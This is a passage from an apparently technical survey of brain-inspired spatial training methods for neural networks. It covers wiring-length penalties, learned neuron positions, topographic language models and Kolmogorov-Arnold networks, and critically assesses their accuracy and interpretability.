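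The networks became more modular than networks trained with L1. According to the University of Cambridge, where the research took place, they also developed hubs, neurons with many connections that pass information across the network. Individual neurons came to respond to a mixture of things, such as several locations in the maze-like task. Brains also have all these features, and the study aimed to explain them. But mixed responses are a drawback for someone trying to interpret the network, just as they are in superposition.

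Sheeran and colleagues later trained 1,000 networks with each of several penalties and measured the entropy of the weights, which is low when a few connections hold most of the total weight. Modular networks trained under the spatial penalty had low entropy, whereas modular L1 networks had high entropy. Networks trained with the distance penalty alone had the lowest entropy, so low entropy did not require communicability.

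They call the resulting connectivity "readily interpretable" given the constraints. This means that one can explain why the strong connections are where they are, which doesn't necessarily tell us what they compute. Even that explanation is incomplete, because length accounted for only about 8 per cent of the variation in connection strength at the end of training. The correlation between strength and length was −0.43 halfway through training and −0.28 at the end.

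### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The best evidence that a wiring cost can improve accuracy is in *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks* (Zhang, Moore and colleagues, 2025). They placed 131 recurrent neurons at random points on a circle and allowed fewer than 10 per cent of the possible connections. During training, the program repeatedly removed connections and added new ones, and was more likely to add short ones. The loss also included a penalty on connection length and weight.

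Accuracy improved on handwritten digits, hand gestures and human movements, in four types of recurrent network and with three rules for replacing connections. The baseline networks were equally sparse, so sparsity alone cannot explain the gain. Zhang and colleagues also report improvements over L1 and L2 penalties. Accuracy and Q both peaked at moderate penalties and fell at stronger ones. These networks were small and very sparse from the start, which may be why a preference for short wires helped them more than it helped BIMT's networks.

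Modular wiring does not seem to improve performance. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) reports no consistent improvement from confining recurrent connections to separate modules while keeping the total number of connections the same. In *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues, 2026), one of the most accurate networks was not strongly modular.

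Shakiba and colleagues built their networks from measurements of a mouse's visual cortex. On three decision tasks, starting weights derived from the neurons' recorded activity improved accuracy most. Using the neurons' real positions instead of an artificial grid gave a further, smaller improvement. The starting weights worked equally well when the researchers reassigned them to different positions, so the benefit did not depend on each weight's position.

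Beyh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, separated the effects of brain geometry from those of other constraints. They trained networks of 100 neurons, each representing a region of the human left hemisphere, on a memory task. Unconstrained networks reached 92.0 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell to 74.3 per cent when inputs could enter only through visual regions and outputs could leave only through certain other regions. Adding a penalty based on the distances between brain regions kept accuracy similar, at 75.9 per cent, and nearly halved the number of training rounds needed, though the unconstrained networks still learned fastest.

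Only the networks with the distance penalty did better than chance at predicting brain scans of people doing a similar task. When Beyh and colleagues scrambled the regions' positions but kept the layout's overall smoothness, the predictions got worse, though they stayed above chance. Geometry thus made the networks more brain-like but no more accurate than unconstrained ones.

### Easier to understand, or only more like a brain?

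With a map of functions, a researcher can remove a whole patch of neurons and see which tasks suffer, or trace the few long connections between patches. Zhang and colleagues did such lesion experiments and found that removing a module affected some movement categories much more than others, although their description of the results for falling contradicts itself. Liu and colleagues reported no lesion experiments in *Growing Brains*, so it remains unclear whether the patches in their networks perform separate subtasks.

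Liu and colleagues first calculated the groups from the neurons' activity and then coloured the map accordingly, so the map itself did not reveal the functions. The same calculation works on an L1 network, where a list of each group's members would contain the same information about function. The spatial layout adds a view of how the groups connect, which helps only if the groups are meaningful units.

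Béna and Goodman's results suggest that modules in a network's wiring may not have specialized functions. Similarly, *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that forcing weights into clusters reduced accuracy and did not give the clusters meaningful roles.

The clearest explanation of how a network solves the 20 tasks came from a network with no map at all, the pool of unconnected neurons that Khona and colleagues studied. Ignoring the nonlinearity, each neuron's activation follows

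$$h_{t+1} = w\,h_t + b_t$$

where w is the weight of its connection to itself and b_t is its input. If w is 1, the neuron adds up everything it receives, so inputs of 2, 0 and 3 leave it at 5. If w is 0, it forgets all but the latest input and ends at 3. The trained neurons fell into two groups, with weights near 1 and near 0. Removing those with weights near 0 had no effect. Removing those with weights near 1 reduced performance to chance on every task except the two that need no memory.

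Khona and colleagues then showed that adding the vector for the task's rule to the vectors for the other inputs was enough to produce the right answers. They understood the network because each part was simple and they could test it by ablation, not because of where the neurons were.

A map of individual neurons would miss some functions that are spread across several neurons. Suppose one neuron's activation is a + b and another's is a − b, where a matters for one task and b for another. Silencing either neuron harms both tasks, so neither belongs to a single-task module. But their activations sum to 2a, and removing that sum would harm only the first task.

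Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found this kind of organization in recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. They looked for two parts of a network such that removing either one would harm only one of two tasks: responding in the opposite direction, or judging which of two stimuli is stronger. In networks with the tanh activation function, an S-shaped curve, the separation score was 0.00 when the parts had to be sets of neurons, 0.37 when they could be combinations found by rotating the axes of the activation space, and 0.47 with more general linear combinations. Networks with softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, already scored 0.59 with sets of neurons.

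BIMT's swaps move whole neurons, so they cannot separate functions that are mixed in this way. Its L1 penalty might separate them, since it seems to have aligned the rings in the modular addition network with individual neurons. Saha and colleagues' test could show whether the penalty has the same effect in recurrent networks, by comparing how well sets of neurons separate the tasks in networks trained with and without it.

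## Later spatial networks: learned positions and larger models

BIMT fixes a set of positions before training and then swaps neurons between them. Gradient descent could instead adjust the neurons' positions along with the weights. However, Mészáros, Knight and colleagues (2025) point out in *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* that if distance only adds a penalty, movable neurons will probably all drift to the centre. In BIMT, the sideways distances would then vanish and leave a plain L1 penalty. A network that learns positions therefore needs another use for distance, and researchers have since let it determine a connection's strength, its delay, or whether the connection exists.

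### Distance as strength

Erb, Boccato and colleagues (2025), in *Training Neural Networks by Optimizing Neuron Positions*, did away with separate weights. Each neuron has a position p in three-dimensional space, and the weight between neurons i and j is

$$w_{ij} = \frac{1}{\|p_i - p_j\|}$$

Neurons that are 2 apart have a weight of 0.5, and neurons that are 10 apart have a weight of 0.1. Because this rule gives only positive weights, each neuron also learns a sign that applies to all its outgoing connections. The number of parameters grows with the number of neurons instead of the number of connections, so the network needs far fewer of them. These are the results on MNIST, averaged over three seeds:

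| Network | Hidden neurons | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned positions, layers a fixed distance apart | 2,048 | 10,574 | 90.18% |
| Learned positions and layer distances | 2,048 | 10,576 | 92.17% |
| Learned positions, all three coordinates free | 2,048 | 13,416 | 93.37% |
| Ordinary MLP | 14 | 11,140 | 94.29% |
| Ordinary MLP | 17 | 13,525 | 95.07% |
| Ordinary MLP | 2,048 | 1,628,170 | 97.45% |

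Even an ordinary MLP with 14 hidden neurons did better than the first three networks. Erb and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the dependence between weights, since moving one neuron changes all its connections. For example, suppose inputs a and b are both at distance 2 from hidden neuron h, and a is also at distance 2 from hidden neuron g. Then b can be at most 6 away from g, so the weight between them is at least 0.17, even if the network would perform better without that connection. An ordinary network could set that weight to zero.

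No weight in such a network can be exactly zero, because no distance is infinite. Every neuron therefore receives some irrelevant input, which may explain why the network withstood pruning well. When Erb and colleagues removed the longest 80 per cent of its connections during training, it was nearly as accurate as the unpruned network. Placing the neurons in spaces with more dimensions, up to 32, raised accuracy, though the gains levelled off beyond 16. Ordinary MLPs with similar numbers of parameters were still more accurate. The rule did better in spiking networks, whose neurons communicate by brief pulses. A spiking network that used it reached 92.2 per cent accuracy, against 90.3 per cent for an ordinary spiking network with about as many parameters.

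Erb and colleagues suggest that a map of the neurons helps explain the network's decisions. They illustrate this with the activations for an average image of the digit 0, but did not test whether the map leads to correct explanations.

### Distance as delay

Mészáros and colleagues kept the weights and used the distance between two neurons as the time a spike, or pulse, takes to travel between them. A spiking neuron fires only when enough input arrives at nearly the same time. Suppose neuron A fires at time 0 at a distance of 5 from neuron C, and neuron B fires at time 3 at a distance of 2. Both spikes reach C at time 5 and may together make it fire. If A moves closer to C, its spike arrives too early to coincide with B's. Long connections are therefore useful, and the network does not collapse into a point.

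The task was to classify recordings of spoken digits, which enter the network as spikes on 700 frequency channels. Most of the analysis used 128 hidden neurons placed on a plane, so 256 coordinates replaced 16,384 separate delays. These networks were about as accurate as networks with freely adjustable delays. However, networks with a single delay for each sending neuron did at least as well, so the spatial layout had no accuracy advantage over this simpler scheme.

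Mészáros and colleagues then added a distance penalty much like BIMT's. They multiplied the L1 penalty on each weight by the length of the connection, divided by the average length. They applied this penalty only to the weights and continued to train the positions on the task alone. With the distance penalty, modularity kept rising as the penalty grew stronger, whereas with a plain L1 penalty it peaked at a weaker setting. The distance penalty also gave the highest wiring efficiency, which compares a network's total wiring cost with the lowest and highest costs possible.

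The wiring efficiency result is almost guaranteed, since the penalty acts directly on wire length. The rise in modularity is more informative, because some of the L1 networks had learned positions and differed only in how the penalty treated distance. At the most extreme penalty strength, though, the networks without the distance cost no longer used their recurrent connections, and removing all of those connections did not hurt accuracy. Their modularity scores at that strength are therefore little evidence of how they work. Stronger penalties also lowered accuracy, as expected.

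The layout carried some meaning. Input channels for similar sound frequencies connected most strongly to hidden neurons in the same area, and the researchers could predict a hidden neuron's position well from its incoming weights. They could not say what the clusters of neighbouring neurons do, which they attribute to the limited timing structure of the task rather than to a lack of specialization in the network.

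### Distance as a switch

In *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction*, Zhou, Dovrolis and Mussmann (2026) used distance to decide which connections exist. Their method is called Learned Wiring, or LeWi. Each neuron has an embedding e, a list of three adjustable numbers that serves as its position. The method compares the squared distance between two neurons in adjacent layers with a fixed radius R:

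$$s_{ij} = R^2 - \|e_i - e_j\|^2$$

The neurons are connected only if s is positive. The connection's weight is then an ordinary trainable weight multiplied by 1/(1 + e^{−s}). With the default R² of 1.5, this multiplier is 0.73 at a squared distance of 0.5 and 0.52 at 1.4, and at 1.6 the neurons are not connected.

Gradient descent moves two connected neurons closer together if a stronger connection would reduce the prediction error, and farther apart if a weaker one would. A connection that has disappeared receives no gradient, so it can return only if the neurons' other connections happen to move the two back within range.

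LeWi does not penalize wiring. About 61 per cent of the possible connections are present at the start, and 29 to 40 per cent remained after training on tasks that split into small parts. Unlike Erb and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues kept a separate trainable weight for every connection, so two connections of equal length can still have very different weights.

They tested LeWi on artificial functions built from smaller ones. In the tree task, for example, four functions each combine two of eight inputs, two more functions combine those results in pairs, and a final function combines the last two results. The training data contain only the inputs and noisy final outputs. The table gives the average test error over training sets of 512 to 32,768 examples, on a scale where always guessing the mean would score 1. For the last column, they gave the network the correct wiring in advance.

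| Target | LeWi | BIMT | L1 | No penalty | Erb and colleagues' rule | Correct wiring given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 0.508 | 0.592 | 0.626 | 0.633 | 0.861 | 0.388 |
| Shared intermediate results | 0.179 | 0.211 | 0.268 | 0.271 | 0.643 | 0.044 |
| Independent modules | 0.008 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.018 | 0.233 | 0.003 |
| Randomly drawn structures | 0.197 | 0.247 | 0.244 | 0.268 | 0.503 | 0.111 |
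| One function of all eight inputs | 0.085 | 0.066 | 0.066 | 0.066 | 0.404 | – |

LeWi had the lowest error of the methods that had to find the structure themselves, except on the single function of eight inputs, which had no structure to find. An ordinary network did better there. Freezing the embeddings or using a fixed random set of connections made the results worse, so sparsity alone does not explain LeWi's advantage. Its advantage over ordinary networks grew when the researchers added 24 irrelevant inputs.

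Zhou and colleagues provide a useful independent test of BIMT. In each case, they tried 32 settings of the learning rate and penalty strength for BIMT and 32 for L1, and chose the best by validation error. Earlier comparisons used a single penalty strength, which could favour one method by accident. With tuned penalties, BIMT had a lower average error than L1 on the tree and the shared results, an equal one on the independent modules, and a slightly higher one on the random structures. The uncertainty intervals overlap, so any benefit from penalizing length is modest at best.

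BIMT also matched or beat ordinary training on all five kinds of target, whereas in Liu and colleagues' experiments it usually raised the error. Limited, noisy data probably explains part of the difference, since penalties reduce overfitting. But Zhou and colleagues chose the penalty strength for accuracy, from a range that began at one ten-millionth. The strength that predicted best may have been too weak to produce a readable network, so the low error does not show that readable BIMT networks are equally accurate.

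The second set of experiments used simulated physical systems, including pendulums, walking robots and robots that handle objects. A network with four hidden layers of 256 neurons predicted how each system would move over 16 steps. Across 17 tasks and seven other methods, LeWi won 99 of 119 comparisons, tied 6 and lost 14. It beat ordinary training on 16 tasks. Against BIMT it won 12, tied 1 and lost 4, its fewest wins against any method. Most of its ties and losses came on robots with many connected joints and on object-handling tasks, where many variables depend on one another.

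LeWi increased the running time of the smaller test networks by 32 per cent and that of the larger ones by 2 per cent. Its sparsity saves no computation during training because the program still evaluates every possible connection.

### Comparing the wiring with the right answer

Because Zhou and colleagues knew how each target function was built, they could check whether a trained network's wiring matched it. They extracted a graph of modules as follows:

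1. Keep only the hidden neurons on an unbroken path of connections from an input to the output.
2. Within each layer, group neurons whose embeddings are close together, using the connection radius as the cut-off.
3. Connect two groups in adjacent layers if more than half of the possible connections between their neurons exist.
4. Test how well a weighted sum of each group's activations predicts each intermediate result of the target function. Match groups with results where the prediction clearly beats that of random groups of the same size.
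5. Compare the connections between matched groups with those in the target function.

On the tree, 68 per cent of the connections in the extracted graph were correct, and the graph contained 58 per cent of the true connections. The F1 score, which combines these two measures and is 1 for a perfect match, was 0.62. F1 scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.78 across four kinds of target and were on average more than three times those of untrained networks and randomized controls. Part of this success came from finding which inputs go together. For connections that start at an intermediate result, the average F1 fell to 0.47.

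These scores measure agreement with a known answer, though they depend on the rule for grouping neurons. A more serious limitation is that step 4 uses the correct intermediate results to label the groups. Someone who did not already understand the network's task would get an unlabelled graph from the first three steps and would still have to work out what each group computes.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether networks use the intermediate results they contain. They searched for the part of a hidden layer that represents one result, replaced its value with the value from another input, and checked whether the output changed as it should under the target function. LeWi networks did better on this test than ordinary ones for the early and middle results of the tree. In BIMT networks, a weighted sum of activations often predicted the intermediate results well, but replacing its value did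 not change the output as expected. Someone could therefore find the right quantity in a BIMT network and wrongly conclude that the output depends on it in that form. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their search may have missed a more complicated representation.

### Larger models and the similarity of neighbours

LeWi has not yet been combined with transformers, and Zhou and colleagues leave this for future work. Larger models have acquired spatial layouts through a different approach, topographic modeling, in which units placed near each other respond to similar inputs.

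Deb, Deb and Murty (2025), in *TopoNets*, arranged the neurons of a layer on a flat sheet. The weights from any one input to these neurons then form a map, like the pixels of a grey image. Their training penalty, TopoLoss, blurs each map by shrinking it to a third of its height and width and enlarging it again. It then rewards similarity between each map and its blurred copy, treating both as long lists of numbers and measuring the angle between them. If θ_i is this angle for the i-th of N maps, the penalty is

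$$L_{topo} = -\frac{\cos\theta_1 + \cos\theta_2 + \dots + \cos\theta_N}{N}$$

The training loss is the ordinary loss plus τ times this penalty. Blurring barely changes a map if neighbouring neurons already have similar weights, so smooth maps have a low penalty.

TopoLoss does not penalize wiring. Multiplying every weight by ten would leave it unchanged but would increase BIMT's wiring-length penalty tenfold. A layer in which every neuron has the same positive weight from every input would reach the lowest possible loss, −1, even though it uses all the long connections. Deb and colleagues took the idea from how a growing brain removes unneeded connections, but TopoLoss itself removes none.

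Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, rewarded similar activations instead of similar weights. They placed the 784 units of each layer on a 28 × 28 grid and used the loss

$$SL = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \mathrm{corr}(r, d)\big)$$

Here r is the list of correlations between the activations of each pair of units, and d is the list of inverse distances between them. The loss approaches 0 if nearby units have similar activations and distant ones do not. To save computation, each training step computes the loss on only five small, randomly chosen neighbourhoods per layer.

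Rathi and colleagues describe this loss as a proxy for wiring length. The proxy makes sense in a brain, where similar neurons within an area often connect to one another. But units within a transformer layer have no direct connections, so placing similar units side by side does not shorten any wiring. Rathi and colleagues also shuffled the positions separately for each layer of TopoLM, because the model otherwise lowered the loss by copying one pattern from layer to layer. Under BIMT, such a shuffle would lengthen many connections between layers.

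This independence between layers also makes topographic training easier to scale. Residual connections force BIMT to keep one order of entries throughout a transformer, and that order cannot suit every layer. TopoLM avoids this conflict by giving each layer its own layout. The success of topographic models is therefore only indirect evidence for BIMT. It shows that a fairly large model can be trained successfully with a spatial constraint, but not with a penalty on long connections.

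*Topoformer* (Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch, 2025) came closer to restricting wires. It replaced a fully connected part of each attention layer with one in which each unit receives input only from units near its own position. It also changed how attention compares two items, so that each entry of a key is multiplied by the sum of a neighbourhood of query entries instead of a single entry. These are fixed limits, like the masks of Khona and colleagues, not penalties on length, and they apply only to attention.

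### What the layout costs

TopoLM follows the design of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with about 124 million parameters. Rathi and colleagues trained it and a non-spatial version of the same model on 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The larger version of Topoformer is a 16-layer BERT-style model trained to fill in missing words. In the table, BLiMP tests whether a model assigns higher probability to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones, GLUE covers tasks such as judging sentiment, and Brain-Score measures how well a model's activations predict human brain activity.

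| Model | Test | With spatial layout | Ordinary twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopoLM | BLiMP | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| TopoLM | GLUE | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| TopoLM | Brain-Score | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Topoformer | GLUE | 0.753 | 0.769 |

Rathi and colleagues say that TopoLM's layout comes at "virtually no cost to performance", but the five-point drop on BLiMP is hard to reconcile with that claim. TopoLM also had a higher prediction loss on new text (3.075 against 2.966), so it gave the correct next token about 10 per cent less probability on average. The gain on GLUE may come from less overfitting, as Rathi and colleagues suggest, but they report only one model of each kind, so it could also be due to chance.

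Topoformer and its twin each had a single attention head. An ordinary model with several heads scored 0.781, so the whole design, including the single head, lowers the score by nearly three points. The largest drop was in judging how similar two sentences are, from 82.1 to 75.1 out of 100. In an earlier one-layer model that classified film reviews, accuracy fell from 83 to 81 per cent with the change to the queries, and to 75 per cent when Binhuraib and colleagues also restricted the connections. Local wiring thus seems to have reduced accuracy more than smoothness did, although the two versions also used different neighbourhood sizes.

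Deb and colleagues applied TopoLoss to several standard models, including two language models with about 125 million parameters each, GPT-Neo-125M and NanoGPT. On BLiMP, GPT-Neo-125M did about as well with TopoLoss as without it, and NanoGPT came close to matching its version without it. Performance fell more clearly in image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. A ResNet-50 with a weak TopoLoss performed about as well as the smaller ResNet-18 without one. In a ResNet-18, applying the loss in the eight places that an earlier topographic model had used lowered performance by 3 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for the earlier model. At the strongest setting, τ = 50, the drop was 25 per cent.

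Deb and colleagues estimate that the loss adds 1 to 2 per cent to the computation, far less than the slowdown that Nainani found for BIMT's swaps. The topographic models also lost less performance than ordinary ones when the researchers removed small weights. Deb and colleagues had not yet trained larger architectures such as LLaMA, Meta's family of language models, but they name this as a next step and expect no difficulty.

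### From clusters to circuits

The clusters in these models correspond to recognizable categories. In Deb and colleagues' image models, units that respond most to faces lie close to those that respond most to bodies and apart from those that respond most to scenes, as in the human visual system. In their language models, clusters differ in how the effect of earlier words on a unit changes with distance. Deb and colleagues tried two mathematical patterns to describe this change, and one kind of cluster fitted neither.

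TopoLM formed separate clusters for verbs and nouns. Rathi and colleagues measured the clustering with Moran's I, which is near 0 for a random arrangement and near 1 when neighbours have very similar values. TopoLM scored 0.48 and its twin scored 0.11. After smoothing that imitates the coarse resolution of a brain scan, the scores rose to 0.81 and 0.60, so much of the apparent order in a smoothed map can come from the smoothing. With another set of words, TopoLM scored 0.80 for concrete words and 0.23 for abstract ones, in line with findings from human brains.

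In Topoformer, the clearest maps separated sentences about living things from those about non-living things, concrete meanings from abstract ones, and seeing from moving. Maps for grammar were weak. When Binhuraib and colleagues compared sentences that differed only in whether the verb agreed with its subject, few units showed a preference.

To draw such a map, researchers choose a contrast, such as verbs against nouns, and test which units respond more to one side. The map shows where those units are, but not which earlier units drive them or whether later layers use them, which a circuit analysis has to establish. In their main results, neither Deb and colleagues nor Rathi and colleagues used the layout to find or explain a circuit. A simple first step would have been to remove the verb cluster and check whether the model made more mistakes with verbs. Rathi and colleagues instead propose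 using the clusters to choose sentences for new brain-scanning experiments, which fits their aim of explaining the brain.

A smooth map may even make circuits harder to trace. Neighbouring units in such a map tend to do similar work, so removing one may change nothing because the others still do that work. Deb and colleagues found that activations varied in fewer independent ways when topography was stronger, a sign of this overlap. Researchers testing a topographic model by ablation would therefore have to remove whole patches of units.

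The evidence for BIMT itself still comes from small networks. In their October 2026 comparison, Zhou and colleagues applied it only to MLPs, the largest of which had about 200,000 weights between its hidden layers. GPT-Neo-125M has more than 600 times that many parameters. It is unclear whether anyone has applied BIMT to a pretrained or full-size language model, as Liu hoped to do in 2023.

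## From spatial training to Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

In April 2024, eleven months after the first BIMT preprint, Liu, Tegmark and colleagues introduced the Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) in *KAN* (Liu, Wang et al., 2024). A KAN learns a curve on each connection, and its nodes only add their inputs. BIMT arranges an ordinary network so that a reader can see its modules, whereas a KAN replaces the weights with curves whose shapes the reader can inspect.

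### What connects the two projects

Liu and Tegmark are the only authors the two papers share. According to Quanta Magazine's *Novel Architecture Makes Neural Networks More Understandable*, they had been trying to make neural networks more understandable for science, without much success. In January 2024, Liu turned in desperation to a 1957 theorem. Tegmark knew of a paper that had dismissed the theorem for neural networks, and he expected another dead end. Liu spent about a week building two-layer prototypes, but none did well on the scientific problems he had in mind. Tegmark then suggested adding layers, and the networks began to show promise.

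The article does not name BIMT, so it is only a guess that BIMT was part of the work that had disappointed them. The KAN paper cites BIMT in its survey of related work as an example of training that encourages interpretability, and puts KANs in the same category, but does not present KANs as an extension of BIMT. The idea of building networks on the theorem is much older than either. According to MIT Physics, researchers had proposed the basic elements of KANs in the 1990s, and Liu said his team "revitalized this idea."

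The two projects share two authors, an aim, and the distance formula √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²) as a test problem. The clearest technical link is neuron swapping, which the follow-up paper *KAN 2.0* adopted as an optional tool in August 2024.

### A theorem about sums of curves

Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold showed that one can build any continuous function of several variables, over a bounded range, from functions of one variable and addition:

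$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\sum_{j=1}^{2n+1} g_j\big(h_{j,1}(x_1)+h_{j,2}(x_2)+\dots+h_{j,n}(x_n)\big)$$

Each inner function h takes one input. The formula adds the outputs of n inner functions, passes the sum through an outer function g, and adds up 2n + 1 such terms. For two inputs, it uses ten inner and five outer functions. Multiplying two positive numbers, for example, takes only one-variable functions and addition: xy = exp(log x + log y).

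The formula looks like a network with one hidden layer of 2n + 1 nodes, and Robert Hecht-Nielsen proposed reading it that way in the 1980s. Girosi and Poggio (1989), in *Representation Properties of Networks*, replied that the theorem was irrelevant. One of their two main reservations, according to Kurkova (1991) in *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant*, was that the one-variable functions are highly nonsmooth; some have fractal graphs.

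A simplified example suggests why. Take x = 0.12 and y = 0.34, spread out their digits to get 0.1020 and 0.0304, and add them. The sum, 0.1324, contains the digits of both numbers, so an outer function could recover x and y and compute anything from them. But the function that spreads the digits has large jumps. When x rises from 0.0999 to 0.1, its value goes from about 0.009 to 0.1. Kolmogorov's functions have no such jumps, but they are still too jagged for gradient descent, which relies on slopes.

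Kurkova answered that the theorem becomes relevant if approximation is enough. She showed that combinations of ordinary sigmoid (S-shaped) functions can approximate all the theorem's one-variable functions as closely as desired, and she estimated an upper bound on the number of hidden units needed. Her result establishes that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it.

Liu and colleagues moved further from the theorem by allowing any number of layers of any width. They argue that most functions in science are smooth and consist of a few simple steps, so a network with enough layers can often represent them with smooth curves. For example, the function

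$$e^{\sin u+\sin v},\qquad u=x_1^2+x_2^2,\quad v=x_3^2+x_4^2$$

needs squares, then sines, then an exponential, which fits three layers. With two layers, smooth curves may not be enough. Quanta Magazine states as a fact that a two-layer KAN cannot represent the group's example exactly, whereas the paper says only that it may not have a smooth two-layer form.

Experiments support the extra layers. On a similar function of four variables, a two-layer KAN with nine hidden nodes, the width the theorem prescribes for four inputs, did much worse than a three-layer KAN with far fewer. The theorem does not describe deeper KANs, however, and Liu and colleagues knew of no version that does. Their own guarantee of accuracy applies only if the target function has a smooth representation with the same shape as the network.

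### Inside a KAN layer

A KAN's shape is a list of the number of nodes in each layer. A [2, 5, 1] KAN has two inputs, five hidden nodes and one output, and therefore 15 connections. Each connection applies its own curve:

$$\phi(x)=w_b\,\frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}+w_s\sum_i c_i B_i(x)$$

The first term is a fixed base function, the same SiLU that BIMT's formula networks applied at their neurons. The second is a spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces. The program divides the range of x into G intervals and places overlapping bumps B_i along it. Training adjusts the height c_i of each bump and the two scale factors, w_b and w_s. Each node only adds up the curves that arrive at it. Because a spline covers a limited range, the program moves the intervals during training to follow the values that x takes.

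A spline with pieces of degree k on G intervals needs G + k heights. A layer from ten nodes to ten nodes has 100 connections. With cubic pieces (k = 3) and five intervals, each connection has eight heights, so the layer has 800 heights, or 1,000 parameters including the scale factors. The same layer of an MLP has 100 weights. A KAN with about as many parameters as an MLP of the same depth must therefore be about a third as wide. Liu and colleagues argue that KANs can usually be much narrower than MLPs, which also leaves fewer curves to read. According to *Hardware-Oriented Inference Complexity of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026), many later variants replace the spline's bumps with other basis functions.

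Splines also allow grid refinement. After some training, the program divides the range into more intervals, fits the finer spline to the old one, and continues training. A larger MLP, by contrast, normally has to be trained from scratch. In theory, doubling the number of intervals divides a cubic KAN's error by 16 if the function has a suitable smooth form. In a test on exp(sin(πx) + y²), doubling divided the measured error by only about eight.

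Too much refinement can increase test error. Liu and colleagues trained a [2, 5, 1] KAN on 1,000 examples of this function and raised G from 3 to 1,000. The test error was lowest near G = 50 and then rose. The network has 15 curves and therefore about 15G parameters. Beyond G = 67, it has more parameters than training examples and can fit the examples without learning the function between them. A [2, 1, 1] KAN, which has only three curves and is easier to read, reached a lower test error on this problem.

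The KAN paper also mentions the brain's layout, but it uses "locality" in a different sense from BIMT. Liu and colleagues note that the brain has distinct modules in different places, so new learning can leave most of it unchanged. In a KAN, each spline bump is local because it covers only a small part of the input range. They trained a KAN on a curve with five peaks, one peak at a time, and it kept the earlier peaks while an MLP lost them. The example had only one input, and they say it is unclear whether the benefit extends to problems with many inputs.

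### Multiplying two numbers

To compute 2xy, a KAN has to express multiplication through curves and sums. Liu and colleagues trained a [2, 5, 1] KAN on multiplication, and pruning reduced it to [2, 2, 1], with six curves. It relied on the identity 2xy = (x + y)² − (x² + y²). With hidden nodes A and B, x = 3 and y = 2, the calculation is:

| Connection | Curve | Result |
|---|---|---|
| x to A | straight line | 3 |
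| y to A | straight line | 2 |
| x to B | square | 9 |
| y to B | square | 4 |
| A to output | square of 3 + 2 | 25 |
| B to output | minus 9 + 4 | −13 |

The output is 12, twice the product of 3 and 2. For xy itself, the last two curves are half as high.

A KAN in *KAN 2.0* solved the same multiplication problem in another way. Its hidden nodes held x + y and x − y, and it used the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. Each curve was as simple as possible, but the paper describes what the curves do together as "far from obvious", since a reader who easily recognizes the parabolas still needs algebra to see that they combine to multiply x and y.

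*KAN 2.0* therefore adds nodes that multiply their inputs. With them, the network needed only one such node and straight lines. The drawing became much clearer because the designers had supplied the operation that the task required. A formula that depended on another operation might still produce a puzzling combination of curves.

### From a trained network to a formula

Liu and colleagues start with a KAN that is larger than necessary and simplify it. They penalize large curves, measuring the size of each as its average absolute output over the data. This is the counterpart of an L1 penalty on weights. They found that it was not enough by itself, because the networks kept many duplicate curves, so they added an entropy penalty for each layer:

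$$S=-\sum_{i,j} p_{ij}\log p_{ij}$$

Here p_ij is one curve's share of the total size of all the curves in the layer. Two curves of size 0.5 have the same total size as one curve of size 1, but their entropy is 0.69 and the single curve's is 0, so the penalty favours the single curve. When the totals are equal, BIMT favours the shorter connection.

The program then removes every hidden node whose largest incoming or largest outgoing curve is below a threshold (0.01 by default). It draws the remaining network with a small plot of the curve on each connection, making smaller curves fainter.

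Finally, the user can replace curves with named functions. If a curve looks like a sine, the program searches for the constants a, b, c and d that make c·sin(ax + b) + d fit it best. It can also suggest functions from a library or name all the curves automatically. Once every curve has a name, further training adjusts only these constants.

Pruning a KAN trained on exp(sin(πx) + y²) left one hidden node and three curves. After the user identified the curves as a sine, a square and an exponential, training recovered the formula with constants of 1.0 and 3.14. The error fell to the limit of the computer's precision, which is strong evidence that the user identified them correctly. BIMT graphs have no comparable check, though this one works so well only on data without noise and for functions with an exact formula.

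With some random seeds, simplification left a larger network than necessary. When the splines had too few intervals, the network split one function across several curves, which made them harder to interpret.

### What changed from BIMT

| | BIMT | KAN |
|---|---|---|
| What training adjusts | a weight on each connection | a curve on each connection |
| Penalty | absolute weight times length | average size of the curve, plus entropy |
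| Position of neurons | affects the penalty | has no effect on training |
| Simplification | weights shrink towards zero | the program also removes whole nodes |
| Drawing | line thickness and colour | a plot of each curve |
| What the reader looks for | groups of connected neurons | familiar functions |

KANs are still trained to be sparse and inspected visually, but their loss no longer penalizes wiring length. A KAN therefore has the permutation symmetry that BIMT was meant to break, so its nodes may appear in any order. The order hardly matters in a network with three hidden nodes.

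The distance formula is an example of how a KAN can be easier to interpret than a BIMT network. Liu and colleagues had to compare the activation of the key neuron in BIMT's network with the formula to find out what the neuron computed. A [4, 3, 3, 1] KAN shrank to [4, 2, 1, 1], the shape needed to compute the formula. One layer takes the two differences, the next squares them and adds the squares, and the last takes the square root. Someone who did not know the formula could read these steps off the plots.

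This advantage seems to depend on eliminating the weights. Liu and colleagues also built networks with learned curves at the nodes and ordinary weights on the connections, and these were much harder to read than KANs on the same examples. The researchers conjecture that the weight matrices leave too much freedom, because many combinations of weights and curves can produce the same function. They present this comparison as preliminary.

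Some later users value KANs for the same reasons. *LabelKAN* (2026), which applies them to bird communities, describes them as more interpretable than standard networks because they are smaller and their curves are visible, but slower to train.

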